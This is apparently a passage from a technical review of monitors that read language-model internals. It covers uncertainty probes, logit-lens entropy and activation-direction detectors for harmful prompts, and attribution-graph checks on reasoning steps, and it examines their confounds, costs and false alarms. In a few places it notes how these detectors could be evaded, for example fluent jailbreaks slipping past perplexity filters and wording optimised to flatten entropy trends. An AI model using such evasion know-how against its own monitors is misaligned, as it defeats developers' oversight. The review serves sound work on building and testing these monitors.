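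Carmichael did not compute a random baseline for the question-answering datasets, but we can estimate when random flagging would do as well as the probe. The probe's best result was 13.4%, for Qwen 2.5 7B on medical exam questions, about 40% of which the model got wrong. Random flagging would match that if the confidence monitor caught a third of the errors, which requires two out of three of its flags to be correct. That is quite plausible, so the probe may have added nothing there. Confidence was also the more precise signal at every flag rate. A fairer test would compare the two monitors together with the confidence monitor alone, with the same total number of answers flagged in each case.

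The results also call for caution because the study has a single author and its largest model has 32 billion parameters. Most of the probes that Carmichael trained on general web text failed on such text, even though probes trained on Wikipedia worked there. In the tests on ordinary text, an error was any token with above-median loss, so half of all tokens counted as errors. Per-token loss is only loosely related to truth, since a reasonable synonym can have a high loss and a popular misconception can have a low one. On confidently stated falsehoods from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around such misconceptions, the probes had AUROCs of 0.499, 0.568 and 0.556, which is close to guessing.

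The probes that Tan and colleagues trained did better on self-consistent errors, probably because their labels recorded whether an answer was true. Tan and colleagues improved them further by giving each answer to a second model and adding a probe on that model's activations. Different models seldom make the same consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen 2.5 14B consistently got wrong. Adding the second model raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. However, the second model has to read every answer, which takes much more computation than running a probe alone.

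## Logit-lens entropy as a detector of harmful prompts

Researchers have also used a model's uncertainty to look for harmful prompts. Such a monitor scores the user's text as the model processes it, so it can block a request before the model responds. Much of the work concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to do something its safety training would normally make it refuse.

### Perplexity filters and the first use of a lens

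*Broken-Token* (2025) describes two perplexity filters that Jain and colleagues proposed in 2023. One compares the perplexity of the whole prompt with a threshold. The other checks the prompt in pieces, so that a long, ordinary prompt can't mask a short, strange passage. Such filters work against attacks that add a string of near-random characters to a request, because a language model gives those strings very low probability.

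Fluent jailbreaks get past perplexity filters. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) ran one on 3,000 records at five thresholds, and it flagged none of them, although 346 were successful jailbreaks. The filter may still be worth running, since it takes little compute and blocks the attacks it was built for, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who writes normal sentences.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) recorded how a model's provisional predictions changed across its intermediate layers on normal prompts, then tested whether the method could flag prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text the model has to process. With the tuned lens, detection was perfect or nearly perfect on five tasks, while the logit lens did worse on most tasks. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden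 States at Scale*, repeated the experiment with a trained lens that needs less compute and got an average AUROC of 0.997 on the same five tasks, where the method was already known to work. On two sets of science questions, with a 70-billion-parameter model, the trained lens scored only 0.80 and 0.67, and the logit lens 0.68 and 0.56.

### Entropy as the model reads a prompt

In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) applied the plain logit lens at eight evenly spaced layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7b. They kept only Hₜ, the entropy of the provisional next-token distribution, at every position t in the prompt except the last. A prompt of T tokens gives a sequence of n = T − 1 entropies per layer.

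Static features, such as the mean and the maximum, summarise the level of the entropies and ignore their order. Trend features measure whether entropy rises or falls along the prompt. One of these is Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of positions, subtracts the number of falls from the number of rises, and divides by the number of pairs:

τ = (2 / (n(n − 1))) Σ sgn(Hₜ − Hₛ), summed over all s < t

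Here sgn is +1 for a rise, −1 for a fall and 0 for a tie. Monotonicity is simpler. It is the share of steps from one token to the next on which entropy moves in a chosen direction d, where d is +1 for up and −1 for down:

m = (1 / (n − 1)) Σ 1[d(Hₜ₊₁ − Hₜ) > 0]

The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the entropies are 5, 3, 4 and 2. Five of the six pairs fall and one rises, so τ is −0.67, and two of the three steps go down, so downward monotonicity is 0.67. The reversed sequence 2, 4, 3, 5 has the same mean and maximum, but its τ is +0.67 and its downward monotonicity is 0.33.

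The experiment paired each of three sets of harmful prompts (AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT) with each of two sets of harmless ones (UltraChat and the benign part of WildJailbreak), making six pairs. Nikolenko and colleagues call the harmful prompts jailbreaks, but AdvBench, at least, consists of direct requests for harmful help that don't try to get around a refusal. The Llama and Gemma models were also pretrained versions with no safety training to get around. The experiment therefore tests whether entropy separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and provides little evidence about prompts designed to bypass refusals.

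The table gives average AUROCs. The first four rows and the last two use the layer about 69% of the way through each model, which did best on average. In the last two rows, harmless prompts from JailbreakBench replace the ordinary ones.

| Signal | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy | 0.663 | 0.861 | 0.657 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.712 | 0.665 | 0.842 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.798 | 0.752 | 0.796 |
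| Monotonicity | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| Mean entropy at the last layer read | 0.912 | 0.919 | 0.638 |
| Monotonicity, JailbreakBench as the harmless set | 0.348 | 0.347 | 0.436 |
| Kendall's tau, JailbreakBench as the harmless set | 0.351 | 0.417 | 0.320 |

Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the useful signal is in entropy's trend rather than its level. Their main evidence compares one pair of datasets, UltraChat and AdvBench. Mean entropy scored 0.669 on Llama, 0.889 on Qwen and 0.617 on Gemma. Tau varied least across the models, from 0.793 to 0.826. Monotonicity scored 0.971, 0.939 and 0.741, the highest of these measures on Llama and Qwen.

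Their own appendix makes the conclusion look less secure. Mean entropy at the last layer came within three percentage points of monotonicity on both Llama and Qwen, and on Gemma the maximum beat both trend features. So a static feature did well on every model, though it was not the same feature each time. (No score in the appendix is below 0.5, which suggests that its direction was chosen afresh for each comparison. That would flatter the weak scores but hardly affect the strong ones.)

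The claim that the signal is concentrated in the middle and later layers has a similar problem. On Llama, monotonicity scored 0.931 at layer 4 of 32 and stayed between 0.926 and 0.947 up to layer 26. Maximum entropy scored 0.930 at layer 0, where the model has done almost no processing and the logit lens tends to give gibberish. This score probably reflects which words a prompt contains or how long it is. The maximum depends on length because a longer prompt has more chances to produce an extreme value, and Nikolenko and colleagues did not control for length.

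The lens itself may introduce another confound. The paper's formula multiplies the activation vector by the output matrix without normalising the vector first. If the code does the same, longer vectors produce larger logits and therefore lower entropy, and the detector would partly measure the activation norm.

### What happens with hard negatives

JailbreakBench includes harmless prompts on the same themes as its harmful ones, such as a question about how to dispose of hazardous medical waste and a request for a fictional biography of someone who commits identity theft. When Nikolenko and colleagues used these as the harmless set, monotonicity scored an average of 0.348 as a detector on Llama, 0.347 on Qwen and 0.436 on Gemma, all worse than guessing.

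Nikolenko and colleagues attribute the drop to overlap between the two kinds of prompt, but overlap would explain a score near 0.5, and some scores were far lower. Against StrongREJECT, monotonicity scored 0.090 on Llama and 0.123 on Qwen, so on Llama the harmless prompt looked more harmful in about nine comparisons out of ten. The entropy trend still separated the two collections very well, but in the wrong direction. It must be responding to something about how the prompts are written, such as length, grammar or phrasing, that went with harm in the six main pairs and with harmlessness in this one. The researchers accept that the signal follows a prompt's structure rather than its harm. They describe it as a score relative to a chosen set of harmless prompts, and their work as a diagnosis rather than a finished detector.

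They also argue that the result does not imply more false alarms in normal use, because ordinary requests don't resemble harmful ones. Most don't, but harmful requests are so rare that even a small share of harmless lookalikes can make most alarms false. Suppose that out of a million requests, 100 are harmful and 10,000 (1%) are harmless questions about subjects such as medicines, security and crime fiction. Suppose also that the threshold is set to catch half the harmful requests and, generously, that the monitor never flags a routine one. If the lookalikes score about the same as harmful requests (an AUROC of 0.5), the monitor flags 5,000 of them along with 50 harmful requests, so 99% of its alarms are false. Even if lookalikes are only 0.1% of traffic, about 90% are false. The measured AUROCs were below 0.5, so the real share of false alarms could be higher.

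Results for a related signal suggest that a detector may fail even without lookalikes. *TERM* (2026) measured attention entropy, which is how widely attention spreads over earlier tokens, in ten models. Attention entropy separated AdvBench from school mathematics problems better than from harmless instructions. On the instructions, many layers of the Llama and Qwen models fell close to 0.5. Mathematics problems differ from harmful requests in so many ways that a detector can easily separate the two without detecting harm. Logit-lens entropy may not fall as far, but a fair test needs a realistic mixture of traffic. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) sets up such a test for other internal jailbreak detectors, using real conversations from WildChat and ToxicChat as the benign traffic and a separate collection of hard negatives.

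### Direction, success and missing baselines

Entropy fell over the course of harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen but rose in Gemma, and nobody has explained why. The method needs no trained classifier, but a developer needs some labelled harmful prompts to find out which way entropy moves in a new model. Nikolenko and colleagues add that fine-tuning could change the direction, so developers may have to estimate it again after an update. If the direction changes and nobody notices, the monitor could start ranking harmless prompts above harmful ones.

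The study also did not check whether any prompt got a harmful answer. This matters because detectors can perform quite differently on successful and failed attacks. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) tested five internal detectors of prompt injection on 2,000 attacks per model and separated successful attacks from failed ones. PIShield, a linear classifier that reads the activation at the last token of the prompt, had an AUROC of 0.898 on failed attacks against a Qwen model but only 0.637 on successful ones. A detector that reads attention heads showed the opposite pattern. For jailbreaks, *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) found that internal scores for harmful intent can rank successful attacks below failed ones. A good score on harmful prompts in general may therefore come mostly from prompts that the model would have refused anyway.

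Nikolenko and colleagues left comparisons with probes, perplexity filters and prompt length to future work. Perplexity would probably have been easy to beat. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) tested perplexity on 12 small models with harmful prompts from AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. Perplexity's AUROC was between 0.515 and 0.667, and at a 1% false positive rate it caught less than 0.5% of the harmful prompts. The missing comparisons with length and probes matter more, because length might explain the entropy signal and probes need much less compute.

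### The cost of reading entropy through a lens

Nikolenko and colleagues call their method computationally lightweight because it needs only one pass through the model. It is light compared with semantic entropy, but every lens reading multiplies an activation vector by the whole output matrix. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector has 4,096 entries and the vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so one reading takes

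4,096 × 128,256 ≈ 525 million multiplications per token

and eight readings take 4.2 billion. The model itself needs about 7 billion to process a prompt token, so the eight readings add more than half as much work again. A developer who already knows the best layer can read only that one and add about 7%. Mean entropy at the last layer costs about the same, because software that serves a model normally computes output probabilities only for the last token of a prompt, and this monitor needs them for all the others.

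A linear probe takes 4,096 multiplications per token, so one lens reading costs as much as 128,256 probes.

Memory can also be a constraint. For a 1,000-token prompt, the logits from eight layers come to about a billion numbers, or 4 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Pettyjohn and colleagues had the same problem when training lenses, so they processed the vocabulary one piece at a time and kept only running totals. This saves memory but does not reduce the number of multiplications. Most of the computation produces a full distribution over the vocabulary, which the monitor then reduces to a single number.

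### Reading a direction instead

A much cheaper approach is to compare the activation vector with a fixed direction. In *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) presented a detector of this sort that needs no harmful examples for fitting. It takes the activations at the last token of 200 safe prompts and finds the direction c along which they vary most. For a new prompt with activation x, it measures the angle

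θ = arccos((x · c) / ‖x‖)

and flags the prompt if θ is unusually far from the average angle μ for safe prompts. With σ as the standard deviation of the safe angles, the score ranks prompts in the same order as ((θ − μ)/σ)². Dividing by ‖x‖ removes the effect of the activation norm, and squaring lets the score flag deviations both ways. That turned out to be necessary. In the Qwen3.5 models harmful prompts had larger angles than safe ones, about 1.80 radians against 1.17, while in the Qwen2.5 models they had smaller ones.

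On six versions of these two small models, the detector distinguished AdvBench prompts from ordinary instructions with an AUROC between 0.937 and 0.964. Scoring a prompt took 0.43 milliseconds. The detector also perfectly separated AdvBench from XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. It therefore seems robust to hard negatives, unlike the entropy trend.

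But the harmful prompts had suspiciously similar angles, with a spread of only 0.03 to 0.05 radians, compared with roughly 0.18 to 0.27 for safe prompts. Llorente-Saguer suspected that this was because AdvBench prompts share a narrow template. The later paper on harmful intent found that every AdvBench prompt ends in a full stop, while almost none of the ordinary instructions do. That punctuation mark alone separates the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99. The earlier paper doesn't mention removing it, and the detector read the last token, which for AdvBench prompts would have been the full stop.

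The later paper removed final punctuation and tested a similar angular score on 12 models and three harmful collections. The AUROC was now between 0.511 and 0.770, and the score caught at most 1.2% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate. Other details changed as well, including the reference direction and the tokens it read, so the full stop may not account for the whole drop. Still, the original results are not good evidence that the angle measures harm. (A full stop can't explain the entropy results in the same way, because HarmBench prompts have no final punctuation and monotonicity still scored 0.956 for them against UltraChat on Llama.)

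With labelled examples, a direction works much better. Llorente-Saguer took 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, averaged the activations in each group, and used the difference between the averages as the direction:

w = (μ_harm − μ_safe) / ‖μ_harm − μ_safe‖,  score = x · w

This had an average AUROC of 0.975 over the 12 models and caught 70.6% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate. Adjusting w to rank the training examples better raised the AUROC only slightly, to 0.982, but raised the share caught to 79.7%. The adjusted direction was fitted on AdvBench and also worked on other datasets. With XSTest prompts as the harmless examples, its AUROC was 0.979 for HarmBench and 0.975 for JailbreakBench, so performance did not collapse on these hard negatives. Nobody has tested it on the harmless JailbreakBench prompts where the entropy trend failed, which would be the most direct comparison.

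The detector adds about 4 milliseconds when the model is processing the prompt anyway. Two safety classifiers, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, were more accurate, catching 99.6% and 93.2% of harmful prompts at the same false positive rate. They are separate language models with seven and eight billion parameters, and classifiers of this kind took 50 to 90 milliseconds per prompt. A third classifier, ShieldGemma, caught only 30.4% despite an AUROC of 0.939. An operator could use the direction to screen every prompt and a classifier to check the ones it flags, but harmful prompts the direction misses would never reach the classifier.

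Updating a model can also make a direction much less effective. For Gemma-3, the direction fitted on the base model caught only 17.5% of harmful prompts in the instruction-tuned version, while a newly fitted direction caught about 75%. In the other three model families, the base model's direction transferred to the instruction-tuned version with small losses. Removing a model's ability to refuse made almost no difference to how well a newly fitted direction worked, which suggests that the detector is not just predicting refusals.

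### Labels do not guarantee that a probe detects harm

Like the entropy trend, a trained probe can track the form of a prompt. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that were at least 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections, then tested them on other collections. A probe for Llama-3.1-70B trained on the ForbiddenQuestions collection recognised 0.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, whereas the harmless training prompts were largely instructions, so the probe may have learned to tell questions from instructions.

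To test what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues rewrote harmful prompts to remove only the harm, for example by replacing "bomb" with "bread" in a request for instructions on making one. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of the rewritten prompts as harmless. When a language model rephrased these harmless prompts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest as harmful.

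These figures can be consistent with Llorente-Saguer's strong results on XSTest because the two studies measured different things. A probe can have a high AUROC and still flag half the safe prompts if its threshold was set on a different kind of text. The studies also used different training data and probed different tokens. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found a milder version of the problem in detectors of prompt attacks, whose performance fell by about eight percentage points when a whole dataset was held out.

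Wang and colleagues showed which kinds of wording set off false alarms, so developers that screen user requests with probes, as Google DeepMind and Anthropic do, can add prompts with that wording to the probes' training data. For the entropy trend, developers can adjust only the layer, direction and threshold, and none of these adjustments would make it rank hard negatives correctly without worsening its results on ordinary prompts.

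Neither Nikolenko and colleagues nor Llorente-Saguer tested prompts optimised to evade their detectors. Someone with a copy of the model could search for wording that keeps the activations away from w or flattens the entropy trend. The entropy trend might well be easier to evade, since rephrasing a request or adding harmless text changes the sequence of entropies without changing what the user is asking for.

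## Checking reasoning steps with attribution graphs

When a model solves a problem in writing, it often goes wrong at one particular step, and finding that step is more useful than knowing only that the answer is wrong. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) describe Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), a monitor they built at Meta to find such steps. CRV draws an attribution graph for every step and uses the graph's shape to predict whether the step is wrong. They tested it against entropy, other output statistics and probes on the same steps, so their study is the most direct comparison of circuits and aggregate statistics.

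### From a written step to a graph

The tests used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on three sets of problems: Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers, and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The researchers used a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, to label each step as correct or incorrect. For the Boolean and arithmetic problems, they also checked the steps with a program and kept only those where the two labels agreed. They discarded everything after the first wrong step, because later steps can be correct arithmetic on a wrong number.

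CRV works in four stages. It first replaces the model's MLPs with transcoders, one for each of the 32 layers. Each transcoder has 131,072 possible features, of which at most 128 can be active on any token. Transcoders imitate MLPs imperfectly, so the tracing software adds whatever a transcoder missed to the graph as an error node, which has no readable meaning.

Next comes the graph. The software starts at the last token of the step, takes up to ten of the most likely next tokens, and traces backwards to find what influenced them. It treats the attention patterns for this input as fixed, so the influence of a feature s on a later feature t is a simple product:

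A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is how active feature s is, and w(s→t) is the effect that one unit of its activity has on t. If a feature for multiplication has activity 3 and a weight of 0.5 to the output "Multiply", the edge between them has strength 1.5. The software then prunes the graph to the nodes and edges that account for about 80% of the influence on the output.

In the third stage, CRV reduces the pruned graph to about 55 numbers, such as the count of active features and the density of connections. A gradient-boosted classifier then turns those numbers into a score for the step. This kind of classifier combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones.

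### Results on Llama 3.1 8B

Energy was the strongest output statistic on arithmetic and GSM8K. It is computed from the logits zᵢ:

E = −log Σ exp(zᵢ)

If every logit rises by the same amount, the probabilities and their entropy stay the same but the energy changes, so energy can carry information that entropy lacks. On the Boolean problems, the highest output probability was the best statistic. The table gives AUROCs.

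| Problems | Wrong steps | CRV | Best output statistic | Entropy | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.925 | 0.765 | 0.600 | 0.542 |
| Boolean | 0.2% | 0.759 | 0.588 | 0.536 | 0.529 |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.702 | 0.626 | 0.567 | 0.559 |

CRV outperformed the other methods on all three sets, by a wide margin on arithmetic. Its usability as a monitor depends on how often it raises false alarms. Zhao and colleagues report a false positive rate of 79.2% on Boolean problems at the threshold that catches 95% of wrong steps. Of 10,000 Boolean steps, about 20 are wrong. CRV would catch 19 of them but also flag about 7,900 of the 9,980 correct steps. Roughly one alarm in 417 would be right, compared with one in 500 if steps were flagged at random.

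CRV's false positive rate on arithmetic was 37.1%, compared with 63.3% for the best alternative. In 10,000 arithmetic steps, CRV would catch 114 of 120 errors and raise about 3,660 false alarms. In 10,000 GSM8K steps, it would catch 627 of 660 errors and raise about 7,440 false alarms.

Catching 95% of errors is a demanding requirement, and the figure for the Boolean problems is also unreliable. The test set had only about 50 wrong Boolean steps, so the two or three hardest ones determine the threshold. CRV looks better at stricter thresholds. Averaged over all thresholds, about 29% of its alarms on arithmetic were correct, compared with 6% for energy. CRV averaged 14% on GSM8K and only 1% on the Boolean problems. An engineer could therefore find many examples of arithmetic errors by starting with CRV's highest scores, but could not rely on it to catch nearly all errors in any of the three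 sets.

The comparison with probes is less convincing than the comparison with output statistics, because the probes did suspiciously badly. On two of the three sets, probes worked best on the embedding layer, where the model has not yet processed any context. Overfitting is a greater risk for a probe, which has 4,096 inputs here, than for CRV's classifier, which has about 55, and the Boolean training set had only about 200 wrong steps. Probes have detected wrong answers much better elsewhere, including the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied, so a better-trained probe might close some of the gap.

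### Performance on unfamiliar problems

Unlike energy, which needs only a threshold, CRV needs labelled errors. Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on the others to see how well the training transfers.

| Tested on | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on Boolean | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on all three | Best output statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.925 | 0.696 | 0.551 | 0.905 | 0.765 |
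| Boolean | 0.616 | 0.759 | 0.458 | 0.652 | 0.588 |
| GSM8K | 0.570 | 0.444 | 0.702 | 0.706 | 0.626 |

When trained only on arithmetic, CRV scored 0.570 on GSM8K, below energy, although both sets involve adding and multiplying. Two of the combinations of training and test sets did worse than guessing. Training on all three sets restored performance on GSM8K and almost restored it on arithmetic, so one classifier can learn several patterns of error, but only if it is trained on examples of each.

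*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied nearly the same graph features to code written by Gemma-2-2B, with one graph for each line. The AUROC was 0.799 for Python, 0.681 for Java and 0.722 for C++, while the best alternatives reached 0.514, 0.575 and 0.591. Classifiers trained on one language and tested on another scored between 0.532 and 0.622. *CodeCircuit* calls this robust generalization, but the best result on C++ from another language was 0.593, no real improvement on the best untrained measure.

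Failures on realistic tasks may be even less uniform. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 57 failures of Qwen3 models on instruction following, coding and mathematics, and drew detailed attribution graphs for 23 of them. No single structural measure clearly separated the failures into groups. The study did not train a detector, and 23 graphs are few, but it gives no sign of a general signature of error that a classifier could learn.

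Energy was a mediocre detector, but on every set except the Boolean one, it beat all the CRV classifiers that had not been trained on that type of problem. This is a strong argument for output statistics when a developer cannot predict what users will ask.

### What the classifier reads

The name of the method suggests that it recognises a faulty circuit. Its inputs are more modest:

- Global statistics: the number of active features before and after pruning, the number of error nodes, and the probability and entropy of the output.
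- Node statistics: the mean, maximum and spread of the features' activity, the average influence of the nodes, the influence of the error nodes, and the number of features in each layer.
- Topological statistics: the number, strength and density of the edges, how central the most connected nodes are, and the length of the paths from input to output.

None of these measures identifies which features were active. If a feature for addition and one for multiplication swapped places in the graph, with the same activity and connections, the classifier's score would not change. Logit-lens entropy also discards the identity of the tokens. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the classifier's input features as "primarily aggregative". They also removed each group in turn on the arithmetic problems.

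| Features | AUROC | False positive rate when catching 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three groups | 0.925 | 37.1% |
| Without global statistics | 0.896 | 44.5% |
| Without node statistics | 0.883 | 49.1% |
| Without topological statistics | 0.909 | 39.2% |

Removing the topological statistics, which depend most on the connections between features, made the least difference and lowered AUROC by less than two percentage points. The three groups overlap, so the table doesn't show how well any of them would do alone. A logistic regression on the same statistics scored 0.895 on arithmetic and 0.738 on GSM8K, where it beat the gradient-boosted trees. Much of the signal therefore seems to lie in individual statistics that rise or fall with errors, rather than in complicated combinations of them.

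One of those numbers, the total count of active features, may simply measure length. Each token can have up to 128 active features in each of 32 layers, or 4,096 in all, so the total should grow almost in proportion to the text. Longer expressions are also harder. The model solved 94.8% of arithmetic problems with three operators but only 52.8% of those with ten. CRV kept its lead on problems with the same number of operators, so expression length can't fully explain that lead. But later steps have more text before them, and the comparison did not include length or step number as a baseline.

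Line position is a bigger worry for the code results. Once a line violated the task, He and colleagues counted every later line as wrong too, so the line number alone should predict the label to some extent. The AUROC rose from about 0.80 on 10-line programs to nearly 0.92 on 30-line programs. They interpret this as a sign that the method works well on complex code, but a classifier that had partly learned to recognise late lines could produce the same pattern.

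Another test in the original study casts doubt on whether the graphs show an error being made. Zhao and colleagues drew graphs at the last token of the previous step, before the model had written any of the step being checked. The AUROC on arithmetic was still 0.860, compared with 0.925 for graphs drawn after the step. On GSM8K, it was 0.703 before the step and 0.702 after. The earlier graphs may show that the model is already preparing the wrong move, or only that a difficult step is coming. Either signal would be useful for a monitor, which could intervene before the error appears. But since the classifier does about equally well before and after a GSM8K step, it is probably not detecting a flaw in how the model carried out the step.

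Even the later graph, built at the last token of a step, traces the model's prediction of the next token rather than the error itself. If the step ends in a wrong number, the model computed that number at an earlier position, and the graph includes that computation only as far as it influences the next token.

CRV is therefore better understood as aggregate statistics computed on a circuit-like graph than as a monitor of a known circuit. Its results show that such statistics can contain far more information about arithmetic errors than the output does, but not that the graph's edges are needed. A classifier that used only the active features and their strengths, without tracing, would have been a valuable comparison.

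### Repairing 7*((5+9)+7)

Unlike entropy, the graph contains features that a person can look up. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with the expression 7*((5+9)+7), which equals 147. The model correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14. It should then have added the other 7, but it multiplied 14 by 7 to get 98 and finished with 105.

CRV flagged the multiplication step. The classifier's most important inputs indicated unusually high activity in a late layer, and the graph contained a very active last-layer feature, number 91814, that the researchers associated with multiplication. They reran the model up to the error and held that feature at zero. The model then added 14 and 7 to get 21, and multiplied that by 7 to get 147.

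In a second example, the model had to evaluate −(5+(4*9)) and finished by subtracting 41 from −1, which gave −42. Strengthening a multiplication feature led it to multiply 41 by −1 instead, which gave the correct answer, −41. He and colleagues repaired a binary search in a similar way. The model had written a line that could make the program loop forever, and suppressing one middle-layer feature made it write the correct line.

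These repairs show that the features affected the outputs, but they are weaker evidence that the features caused the faulty reasoning behind the errors. A last-layer feature acts almost directly on the choice of the next token, so setting the multiplication feature to zero may have mainly made the word "Multiply" less likely, leaving "Add" as the obvious alternative. The studies report individual successes but no success rate, and they do not compare the intervention with suppressing another feature or asking the model to try again. The same intervention would presumably damage a step where multiplication was right.

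The repairs also needed a researcher to search the graph, interpret a feature and choose what to do with it, because the classifier gave only a score and some important statistics. This is a reasonable way to investigate an incident, when an engineer has time to test several explanations, but the method can't yet explain an alarm automatically.

### Where the cost comes from

Zhao and colleagues present CRV as a scientific instrument. They say it takes too much computation to be a practical verifier, orders of magnitude more than methods that read outputs or activations.

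Part of the computation has to be done before monitoring starts. Training the transcoders took 10 billion tokens and 32 H200 GPUs. Each transcoder has an encoder and a decoder, each a matrix of 4,096 by 131,072 numbers, so the 32 transcoders together have about 34 billion parameters, more than four times as many as the model they are used to explain. A developer would have to train new transcoders for another model, and perhaps after a major update.

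Just finding the active features is expensive too. The encoders need

32 × 4,096 × 131,072 ≈ 17 billion multiplications per token

while the model itself needs about 7 billion. The tracing comes on top of that. To find the edges into a node, the software runs a backward pass from that node through the earlier layers. CRV allows up to 4,096 feature nodes and handles 16 at a time, so one graph can require 256 batches of backward passes, and every reasoning step needs its own graph. Energy, by comparison, uses logits that the model has already computed.

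Memory limits the length of text that can be analyzed. He and colleagues skipped prompts longer than 550 characters. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) report that CRV, run on an 80-gigabyte GPU, ran out of memory on two of their four datasets.

Their own method, CIE-Scorer, traces fewer tokens and uses entropy to help choose them. It addresses a slightly different problem, whether the written reasoning reflects the computation that led to the answer. For each sentence, it discards the tokens with the lowest entropy, on the assumption that little reasoning happens where the model's next token is nearly certain. It then replaces each remaining token in turn, has the model regenerate the rest of the sentence, and measures how much the rest changes. Only the few most influential tokens enter the graph.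 A neural network condenses the graphs into one vector per sentence, and the method compares these vectors with the model's ordinary activations for the same sentences. It treats a large mismatch as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

This cut peak memory by 48–55% and the number of traced tokens by 62–69%. It was 47% and 68% faster than CRV on the two datasets where CRV could run. It was also more accurate on TruthfulQA, at 78% against CRV's 68%, though CRV was designed to find wrong steps, not unfaithful ones. Choosing tokens by entropy alone reduced the accuracy to 70%. The saving is small compared with the gap between CRV and a probe, which is a factor of thousands.

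Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, avoid transcoders altogether. They trace the MLPs' own neurons and score each one by multiplying its activation m by the effect of a small change in it on the leading output logits:

α = m × ∂(sum of top logits)/∂m

A single backward pass gives this score for every neuron, and the software keeps only the neurons that score above a threshold before it computes the edges. A clustering algorithm then groups neurons that depend on similar parts of the input and have similar effects on the output. Language models write and score a description of each group. This removes some of the manual work that the arithmetic repair needed.

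The method saves the compute needed to train and run transcoders. But Arora and colleagues used their graphs for explanation, so it is unclear whether a classifier would detect reasoning errors from them as well as CRV does.

### How faithful the graphs are

A graph is only worth computing if it describes the model correctly. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested whether graphs do this on a task for which researchers had already found a mechanism by other means. GPT-2 Small is given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and has to complete the second year with a number above 11. Earlier work had found neurons that raise the probability of later years and lower that of earlier ones, whatever the starting year.

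Goodfire trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers. The attribution graph contained sensible features that respond to large numbers, but they did not closely match the known neurons. One of the most influential features promoted late years almost regardless of the starting year, so it would favour 62 even after a starting year of 90. Another affected the output only when the starting year was between 6 and 14. Because Goodfire built the graph from one prompt, the graph may have included features that matter for 1711 and missed those that handle other years. The best transcoders also had a token accuracy of only 59%, which suggests that they missed much of the model's computation.

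A graph can also mispredict what happens when someone changes a feature. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studied SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features, as CRV's transcoders do. A feature just below the cutoff counts as inactive, but a small change can make it active. In small Pythia models, setting one feature to zero changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. A standard attribution graph assumes that the same features stay active, so it misses all of these changes.

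Li measured the resulting error on a scale where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is the error from predicting no change. For one pair of SAEs, the standard graph scored 0.739, while a corrected graph, which reselects the active features after the change, scored 0.121. But the corrected graph was worse at predicting the model's output on a grammar task, and on a GPU it took 3.5 times as long as running the changed model to get the exact answer.

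Such errors matter more for explanation than for detection. A classifier can learn from a distorted graph as long as the distortion is consistent, but an engineer who uses the graph to plan a repair may expect the wrong effect. Rerunning the model after each intervention, as Zhao and colleagues did, is the safer test.

### Whether different inputs give the same circuit

CRV computes a new attribution graph for every reasoning step, so it doesn't depend on finding one circuit for arithmetic. A monitor would need less compute if it identified the circuit once and then checked whether it runs properly, but the circuit would have to be similar across inputs.

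Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, tested this with tasks such as making a verb agree with its subject. They found a circuit for each of 1,000 sentences and measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either:

J = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|

If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 50, J is 50/150, or 0.33. In GPT-2 Small, circuits for sentences with similar templates overlapped substantially, but the templates fell into two groups, and circuits from one group barely overlapped with circuits from the other. In one case, the researchers used a circuit from one sentence to push the model towards plural verbs in another, but the model moved towards singular ones. Training models to have sparser connections did not clearly solve the problem. Wu and colleagues conclude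 that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to obtain, because people can phrase the task in countless ways.

A monitor built on one group of templates could then raise false alarms on the other group, where the model does the same task through different connections. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a related instability, in which swapping in equivalent examples can produce a substantially different circuit.

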